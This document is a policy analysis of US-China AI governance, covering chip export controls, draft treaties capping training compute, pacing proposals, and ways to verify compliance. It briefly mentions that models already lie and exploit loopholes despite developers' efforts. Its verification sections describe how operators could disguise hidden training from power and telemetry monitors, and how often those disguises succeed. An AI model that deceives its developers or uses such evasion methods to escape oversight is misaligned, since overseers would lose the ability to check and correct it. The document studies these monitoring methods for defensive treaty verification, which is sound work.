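In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to control exports of model weights as well as chips. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to most countries. The rule exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

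The rule therefore provides no evidence about whether such a control works. Enforcing it would have been different from enforcing controls on chips, because a customs officer can't intercept a file sent over the internet. A licence can govern a company's own decisions, such as whether to place a copy of its model in a foreign data centre, but theft has to be addressed through security standards.

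A government can also restrict a model without this kind of rule. The United States had not enforced the control on weights for over a year when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were also discussing limits on overseas access to the country's most capable models. If both governments license exports of weights, a protocol could at least require them to use the same threshold and to notify each other before cutting off existing users.

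### Measures the parties could accept together

| Measure | What it would show | State in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip, and where it should be | Technically simple; no international registry | Chips sold before it starts; secret production |
| Sale reporting | How many chips go to each buyer | American exporters report some sales to BIS | Front companies; reports are normally confidential |
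| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Optional software exists; an American chip-tracking bill is pending | Does not show who uses the chip remotely |
| End-user inspections | Whether the chips are at the declared site | In use, with the host country's cooperation | Slow; inspectors see only some sites |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents the computing power | Conditions of some American licences | Hidden owners; small rentals |

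A registry would record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory, and owners would report each sale, move or disposal. Because so few factories make these chips, inspectors could compare the registry with the factories' output. Chinese factories would have to take part too, or China could build up a stock of unrecorded chips. To find chips already in use, the draft treaty would combine sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, intelligence and inspections. This process would take time and probably miss some chips.

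Sale reports are the easiest measure to start with because exporters already compile them for licences, but they are useful only if they identify the real buyer. *USA genehmigen laut NYT Nvidia-Chips für Firmen mit leeren Büros* (Seyfferth, 2026) relays a New York Times finding that BIS had approved H200 sales to companies with empty offices. The House committee's records also include requests by Nvidia to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries. Under a protocol, the importing state could confirm that a buyer is genuine before the exporter ships, which would make that state partly responsible for later diversion.

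Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server and can't be in mainland China. Relaying the message to a distant chip adds delay, so a smuggler can't make that chip seem nearby unless someone has extracted its key.

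In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators track their chips. A protocol would need a version that the owner can't switch off or fake. China might not accept one designed by an American company. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features in the H20 chip. Baker and colleagues also regard untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for features built into chips. They suggest that if the same feature could disable a chip, several parties should have to approve its use.

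A location check would not have exposed the renting of chips abroad, because a chip in Malaysia that serves a Chinese company is where it is supposed to be. Customer checks by cloud providers can help detect such rentals. The November rule requires data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. It also counts sites together if they are linked to share work, which makes it harder to split a large training run among several providers. A company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power at separate sites for other work.

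Inspections can establish whether chips are at their declared locations. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and its agents visited the company with Singapore police in June 2025. That visit depended on a friendly government. For inspections in a rival's territory, an agreement would have to guarantee access and, because servers are easy to move, set a deadline for granting it.

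### Smuggling and China's own production

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Court cases confirm that smuggling happens, but they cover only what investigators found. One case made public on 8 December 2025 involved $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. At $31,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips.

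Estimates of China's own output vary almost as much. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* implies that China's total capacity for 2026 is about 450,000 H200-equivalents, since it describes 900,000 as twice that capacity. Introl is a vendor, so its figure deserves less weight. Huawei's chips are also weaker than the H200, so the counts are not directly comparable.

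If China can make several hundred thousand AI chips a year, import controls alone can no longer prevent it from assembling a large training cluster, though they can limit the number and quality of its chips. A registry that covered only imported chips would miss a growing share of the total.

### Do export controls help or hinder an agreement?

The argument for using chips as leverage is that China would accept limits on AI in return for them. The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications suggest strong demand. Chinese companies also rent computing power in Malaysia, which they would be unlikely to do if they had enough at home.

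But the Chinese government doesn't seem to want relief from the chip controls as much as its companies do. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) argues that Beijing no longer treats relief as a top priority, because the controls push Chinese companies to work with domestic suppliers. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) makes a similar point, and China's slow approval of H200 imports supports both. Offering H200s would therefore gain little from Beijing. The newest chips and the machines for making them would be more tempting, but the United States least wants to give those up.

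The United States has also been using its leverage for purposes other than AI safety, and a concession already made to protect a trade truce can't be offered again in an AI agreement. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that Trump had made export controls "a bargaining chip" in wider negotiations with China. The Commerce Department had held off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne.

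Opponents say the controls destroy trust. In July Xi criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, which observers took as a reference to the chip rules. The rules make China more likely to see a cap on training as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. The American rules have also changed so often that China has reason to doubt any relief from them would last.

The friendly meeting in Shenzhen in November came only three days after the new chip rules, which suggests that distrust over chips doesn't prevent modest cooperation, such as an incident channel. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping export controls out of the AI talks for that reason. That works while the talks cover only testing methods and alerts, but it would not work for a limit on training, because the number of chips each side has would determine how much it gave up by accepting the limit.

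### Could verified use replace country-wide bans?

Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to a whole country. American companies would earn more, Chinese hospitals and shops could use the chips, and military or unapproved uses would remain prohibited.

China would have to accept foreign oversight of its commercial data centres. The main risk for the United States is that it can't take chips back. If China left the agreement after receiving 500,000 of them, it would keep the computing power and could expel the inspectors. The United States could reduce that risk by selling in small batches and making each batch depend on successful inspections of the last. This would also give China a reason to stay, at least until its own factories caught up.

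The technology is not ready for this on a large scale. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, determined states could get around both the methods built into chips and those using separate devices. A trial could start with H200s, which BIS already licenses for China, at a few declared data centres that accept regular inspections. A violation would do limited damage because H200s are no longer the best chips, and both governments would learn whether the checks worked before relying on them for anything more valuable.

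## Could an agreement cap or slow AI training?

Trade controls affect who has AI chips. An agreement could also limit how their owners use them, by banning training runs above a certain size or slowing the research that leads to new models.

The most complete text of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades.

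### The institute's draft agreement

The draft regulates training runs by their total compute. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they must report the run in advance and get approval. Above 10^24, the draft bans training.

To get approval, a developer must hand over its training code, data and an estimate of the compute. It may use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be present at the data centre and agree in writing, and either can refuse. At 2024 rental prices, a training run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000, so this procedure would apply to some very small projects. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

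People could keep using models that existed when the agreement took effect, but could not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues chose this rule because the weights of many large models are already public, so governments cannot stop people from using them but may be able to stop people from making major changes to them.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

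Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a cap of 10^24 FLOP because it was slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, which leaves some margin for better training methods. They compare the cap to a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

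### Why sixteen chips?

At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. The time they need to reach each threshold is therefore:

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.56 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18 days

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.56 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days for the lower threshold and two years for the upper one, because they assume the chips run at 50% of full speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. On either estimate, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could soon pass the lower threshold but would need years to reach the upper one.

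The table gives times for larger groups of chips running at 40% of full speed. The last column shows when Scher and colleagues expect countries to register groups of each size.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 |
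| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |

The treaty text gives countries only 120 days to find and consolidate every group of chips above the limit, so under the draft's own schedule they would miss that deadline for the smallest groups. The largest data centres are easy to find but could break the cap in an afternoon, so inspectors would also have to know what the chips were being used for.

Small sites could matter if their owners worked together. If a hundred sites with 16 chips each could train one model over the internet without losing speed, their 1,600 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days. The draft therefore restricts research into training methods that work across scattered sites.

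### Limits on research

That restriction is part of a wider one, which is the most unusual part of the draft. Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. In a little over four years, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22, and anyone with 16 chips could train it in 18 days. Some advances beat this trend, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saved about two years' worth of compute on its own.

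The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make those chips. A technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Parties could not fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular uses, such as finding drugs or modelling the climate, could continue if it did not make general-purpose models more capable.

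Each country would have an agency that stayed in contact with researchers and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without attracting attention.

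Weapons policy offers mixed precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. A less coercive example is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects. Governments could similarly pay AI researchers to work on something else.

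### What AI could still do under the cap

The cap would stop new large models without removing existing ones. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and have trained many more since. If the draft took effect today, approved users of models like Claude Mythos Preview could keep using them to find software flaws, and so could anyone who had stolen a copy.

New models below the cap could also be quite capable. Llama 3 8B was already under it in 2024. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that works through mathematics and programming problems step by step, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed to match a given model falls to a third each year, developers have been able to match R1 within the cap since about April 2026. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, from August 2025, used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP and should be matchable within the cap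 from about January 2027. These dates assume steady progress, so they could be wrong by many months.

Scher and colleagues focused on training because, in August 2025, existing models seemed unable to do much to bring superintelligence closer. They warned that once models could automate much of AI research, an agreement would also have to control how people used them, which requires more intrusive checks. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 suggests that models are close to that point or already past it. Tracking human researchers would also achieve less if AI agents did more of their work.

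### The costs its authors admit, and the stages

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI abilities, end the American lead in AI, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over data centres and researchers. They still prefer the agreement to a race to superintelligence.

They also accept that no government is ready to sign, so they sketch six stages:

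1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on controlling superintelligence, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and the balance of power.
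6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

By December 2026 the two countries had agreed to only a few parts of the first two stages. Their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is a starting point for the first stage, and the planned channel for AI incidents belongs to the second. They had not promised to avoid AI cyberattacks on infrastructure or to announce training runs.

### The 2023 treaty by Miotti and Wasil

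The earlier draft by Miotti and Wasil also sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, but it bans possessing and using models above that level as well as developing them. Companies would have to withdraw most of their best products, and people would have to delete open-weight models they had already downloaded. The draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they need. Governments would have to practise stopping a dangerous training run. The ban could end once an international agency had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

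Miotti and Wasil would lower the thresholds instead of restricting research. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, the threshold for their ban would have to drop to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP after four years to keep that level out of reach. A training run of that size would cost less than $10,000 at 2024 prices. Negotiators would therefore have to choose between restricting research and extending the ban to ever smaller computers, unless they meant the cap to last only a few years.

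The 2023 draft also has a loophole because it defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, whereas developers now mostly train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Under a literal reading, most current training would not count toward its thresholds. The institute's draft counts operations in any format.

### Slowing down without a cap

A milder proposal is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July by 1,171 staff at the leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but wanted governments and companies to have the option, because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

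In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined a law for American developers. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without people understanding or taking part in the work.

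Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait. It has also delayed its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the details. Anthropic delayed pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment (getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

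The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated what several of these measures would achieve. The first three estimates below are medians from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The last is from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
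| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI |

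The estimates for the waits assume that companies apply the waits throughout the period when AI is taking over research. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, which he calls generous. The estimates are very uncertain and come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown.

A six-week delay may postpone dangerous AI by only a few days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a delay can hurt a company's sales without doing much to postpone dangerous AI.

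Larsen and Dean's proposal would require companies to disclose how they divide their computing capacity, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In one example, a company cuts the share it uses for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and uses the rest mainly to serve more customers. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining a limit on research computing with a waiting period, because the limit slows research immediately while the wait has more effect in the long run.

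Either measure would be hard for rivals to verify. Inspectors would have to distinguish capabilities research from other work on the same chips, or find out which model a company's researchers were using.

### The case for a halt

Scher and colleagues argue that developers don't know how to control a superintelligence and are unlikely to learn in time. Nobody can fully interpret a model's weights, so developers can't simply give it the goals they want. Models already lie and exploit loopholes despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies a halt. That figure comes from expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at all tasks. The survey shows that many researchers are worried, but it does not measure the risk.

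Amodei replies that the risk depends on how companies build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. Anthropic also profits from continuing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it.

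Developers also hope that AI will help solve the alignment problem, which would shorten any halt. Scher and colleagues doubt that the first systems able to do such research will be both capable and trustworthy enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the problem will take to solve. If it takes a year, American companies might slow down enough without China's help. Lifland expects it to take many years, in which case an international agreement is probably necessary.

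A second argument for limits is that if AI takes over AI research, new abilities could appear faster than anyone can test them. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for proof of danger to braking only near the edge of a cliff. He also doubts that regulators could approve models one at a time, because nobody knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. A limit on compute or research would not require regulators to judge whether each model is safe.

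In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to stop development and then resume in a worse position. This could happen, for example, if factories kept producing chips during a halt and the agreement then collapsed, because developers could make up for lost time very quickly. To address this risk, the institute's draft would let the United States and China limit chip production. Leicht prefers to adjust the speed of development, though he admits that nobody has yet worked out how.

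Tools for halting AI development could be worth building even if governments never use them. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safe AI requires better safety methods, ways to judge risk, and the ability to hold back development. Someone who trusts today's safety methods could still want a way to stop development if those methods failed.

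### The case against a halt

The most immediate drawback of a halt is that it would delay things people need. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die during a halt lasting decades who could have been cured. Scher and colleagues would still allow medical AI, and they argue that people can recover from most disasters but not from extinction. Allowing medical AI helps less if the cures depend on stronger general-purpose models.

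A party could also cheat. A state that hid 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a site of that size. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. But a model just over the cap would not be superintelligent. The same 1,000 chips would take about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which would give inspectors and whistleblowers more time, although secret advances in training methods would shorten that time.

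A cap could also make the current leaders' advantage permanent. Under the institute's draft, today's large developers could keep selling models that no newcomer could legally match, and the United States and China would at first control the agreement. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course could concentrate power much more, with perhaps one to ten people controlling superintelligence. That is a good reason to have some agreement, but it does not justify protecting particular companies. Miotti and Wasil's ban on using large models would treat companies more equally, but it would take useful products away from everyone.

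Restrictions on research would affect people who don't want to build anything dangerous. A lecturer, for example, could break the law by teaching a better training method. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea and promise to keep them narrow. The best argument for them is that a fixed cap would lose most of its effect in about four years without limits on research. A government that found policing research unacceptable could still support a shorter cap to gain time for safety research.

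Finally, a country that stops alone may fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American halt, and Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. America should therefore lose less of its lead during a short slowdown. But China would continue its own research, so an American halt lasting years would still need China to join.

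In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short to avert the danger. He supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI begins to improve itself. Waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks, less than half of the six months that Scher and colleagues expect an American halt to add.

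## How could each side check that the other complies?

A state that caps its own training takes a risk if its rival can train larger models in secret. None of the agreements between the United States and China on AI includes a way to check compliance. Written declarations don't remove the risk, because a company could make up figures that agree with each other.

### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the research and interviewed 18 specialists, assume that states and companies declare their large data centres and what they use them for. Inspectors then have to establish that:

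1. the declared work took place as described, so that a model really came from the training run in its declaration;
2. the declared work follows the rules, for example because the model passed the required tests;
3. the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
4. nobody has a large data centre or collection of chips that the inspectors don't know about.

If all four are true, nobody has committed a large violation, meaning one that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. A single gap is enough to allow cheating. For example, thorough tests of declared models achieve little if a rival can train a different model at a hidden site.

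Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checking. Each uses a separate kind of evidence that could in principle cover all four points, so a side that cheated would have to evade every layer in use.

| Layer | What it observes | What stays secret | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data that a chip handles | Models and data, if the chip's security holds | Basic versions on sale | A state could probably break them |
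| Network taps | Data moving between chips, or in and out of a site | The data itself; inspectors keep only short fingerprints | Detailed designs | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors, with partial re-running | Power use and similar signals; samples of the work | Code and data, which stay in a sealed facility | Laboratory tests | Imprecise totals |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Anything outside agreed topics | Could start soon | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
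| Staff interviews | Answers, and contradictions between them | Anything outside agreed questions | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Only what the other side manages to hide | In use already | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

### Security features in the chips

Many chips already have secure boot, which restricts them to approved system software. That software could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted information without revealing it to each other. State B's institute could then test Northlake's Heron-3 without seeing its weights or showing Northlake the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

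This layer gives the clearest view of what a chip is doing, because with the other five, inspectors have to infer it from outside. However, the inspected state has the chips in its own buildings and may have made them too. The security record is also poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification, and Intel counted 55 flaws discovered during 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's features of this kind. Makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

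Chips also report simpler readings, such as their temperature and power use. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested whether software could recognise AI work from such readings when the operator was trying to disguise it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine readings a second apart during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, and their software told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the software in response. Its accuracy was between 43% and 87% against the hardest previously unseen disguises.

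That is a good result for readings that cost nothing to collect and reveal no code. But it assumes that the operator can't falsify the readings, and chips don't yet have the protection needed to prevent that.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Taps between chips could show whether the traffic fits the declared work. For taps to capture all the traffic, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware that connects the chips, which they often build into the same package as the chips.

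*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping only the cables between a data centre and the outside world. A device would compute a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes and would later choose some at random. The operator would then have to supply the matching data to a sealed facility, which would compare it with the work the operator had declared.

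A fairly small number of random checks goes a long way. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, the chance that 3,200 checks include at least one false record is:

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96

The design would also include a passive splitter on the optical cable, so that the operator could see every hash that leaves and confirm that nothing else is sent with it. Neither side would then need to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

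Placing taps on the network cables at the edge of a site is so far only a design. The taps would not stop secret training inside the building, though they should make it hard to send the results out by cable. Inspectors would still have to watch the doors for results carried out by hand, and the taps would reveal little about results that the operator uses only inside the site.

### Sensors outside the chips, and re-running samples

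An inspector can also clip a sensor to a chip's power cable, where the operator's software can't change the reading. Training has a recognisable pattern of power use because the chip regularly stops to update the model's weights, which causes a brief dip in power. These dips don't happen when people are only using a model.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of the current drawn by one Nvidia H200. Their software sorted the recordings into training, ordinary AI use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, each with software that had learned from the other three. The software caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for a dip in the current raised detection under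 the fourth to at least 98%. They designed that rule after seeing which disguise worked best, so this result is weaker evidence about disguises nobody has tried. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which is itself a useful deterrent.

A monitor could instead learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 GPU with a small model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if an operator corrupts the recording of permitted work that the monitor learns from, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely. They could also test the monitor with known training, though Kimpson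 found that this reveals only some faults.

Rahman and Tajdari tested up to eight chips at once, and the two experiments with external sensors used one chip. Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods works across a data centre whose operator keeps adapting.

Sensors may show that a chip was training a model, but not which one. To check that, inspectors would rerun random segments of the declared work on trusted chips and compare the results. Even honest results may not match exactly, because chips round their numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. A dishonest operator could therefore blame a mismatch on rounding.

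Researchers have made progress on this problem:

- *DiFR* (2025) describes a check on a model's answers that allows for rounding. It recognised a model compressed to four bits per weight almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output.
- *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes the allowance. Its method predicted a model's exact outputs on four Nvidia chips from different generations, so the result is a simple pass or fail.
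- *OPEN-1B* (2026) applies the idea to training. An auditor can replay any step of the run on a single device, because the run fixed the exact order of the data in advance. Parties would have to agree on such a method before training began.

The first two methods could also help an institute check that a company has released the same model the institute tested and approved. The institute could keep the approved version in a sealed facility and compare that version's answers with those of the public service. For this comparison, the company would have to reveal the random numbers it used to choose each word.

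### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Training a frontier model takes many people, and any of them might report a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Those lists leave out others, such as the people who build and maintain data centres.

Baker and colleagues outline a programme in which relevant employees would regularly visit an office that the inspectors had secured. Every visit would last the same time, so an employer couldn't tell who had reported something. The employees could check the parts of their employer's declaration that they know about. Rewards might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported awarding about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023.

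Parties could set this up quickly, because it needs no new technology. It would probably work better against a company than against a government that gives a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched team. It may also become less effective as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will know what the project is doing. Even then, a secret project would need some managers and people to run the building.

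Interviews can uncover violations even when employees don't intend to reveal anything, because inspectors can ask many of them the same questions and look for contradictions. This works less well if staff have rehearsed their answers or know very little. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission by recruiting agents, intercepting messages and breaking into computers. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But an agency may be unwilling to publish evidence that would expose its source, and other countries may not take its word. Smaller states would have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other. A state that breaks into a rival's data centre to look for violations could also steal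 the AI models there.

### A compute account

To establish that a known data centre has done no undeclared work, inspectors can compare what its chips could have done with what the operator has declared. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40% of full speed for 90 days. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

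The operator has declared 2.0 × 10^25, leaving a gap of 1.1 × 10^25. That would be enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example almost twice. It would also be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and eleven times the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. But the gap may have an innocent explanation.

| Explanation | What it would mean here | How inspectors could check |
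|---|---|---|
| The chips ran slowly | They averaged 26% of full speed, not 40% | Re-run samples on similar chips and time them |
| The chips stood idle | They did nothing for about 32 of the 90 days | Compare power records with maintenance logs |
| The chips repeated some operations | They performed up to about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to complete the declared work | Examine the training code in a sealed facility |
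| The operator hid some work | Up to 1.1 × 10^25 operations went to something else | Look for unexplained traffic or power patterns; interview staff |

To save memory during training, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again when they need them. In the formula C = 6ND, this can raise the 6 to about 8, which accounts for the third row. It would still leave about 0.4 × 10^25 operations unexplained.

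Inspectors can count chips and days fairly exactly, but they have to estimate how close to full speed the chips ran. In this example, each percentage point of full speed is worth 7.8 × 10^23 operations. If inspectors can only establish that the chips ran at between 37% and 43%, the total lies between 2.9 and 3.3 × 10^25. They would still notice a gap of roughly 10^25, but the three-point error could hide a run of 2.3 × 10^24, more than twice the institute's cap. To catch a run of 10^24, they would need to know the chips' speed to within about 1.3 points, or 0.13 points at a site with 100,000 chips.

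Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to make the estimate. Inspectors could assume that the operator did the declared work about as efficiently as possible, and ask what the chips did in the remaining time. They could calculate the number of operations from power use. Or they could check whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work at each moment. An honest but inefficient operator would fail the first test, so inspectors might have to help it use its chips more efficiently.

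Power use turns out to be a poor guide to the number of operations, because the energy that one operation takes depends heavily on how the chip performs it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's A100 chip. They assumed a perfect meter and an inspector who could confirm the declared work. Even so, they found a case in which the chip did hidden work equal to 41% of its full-speed capacity without drawing suspicious amounts of energy. The most they could rule out was hidden work above 116% of capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared kind.)

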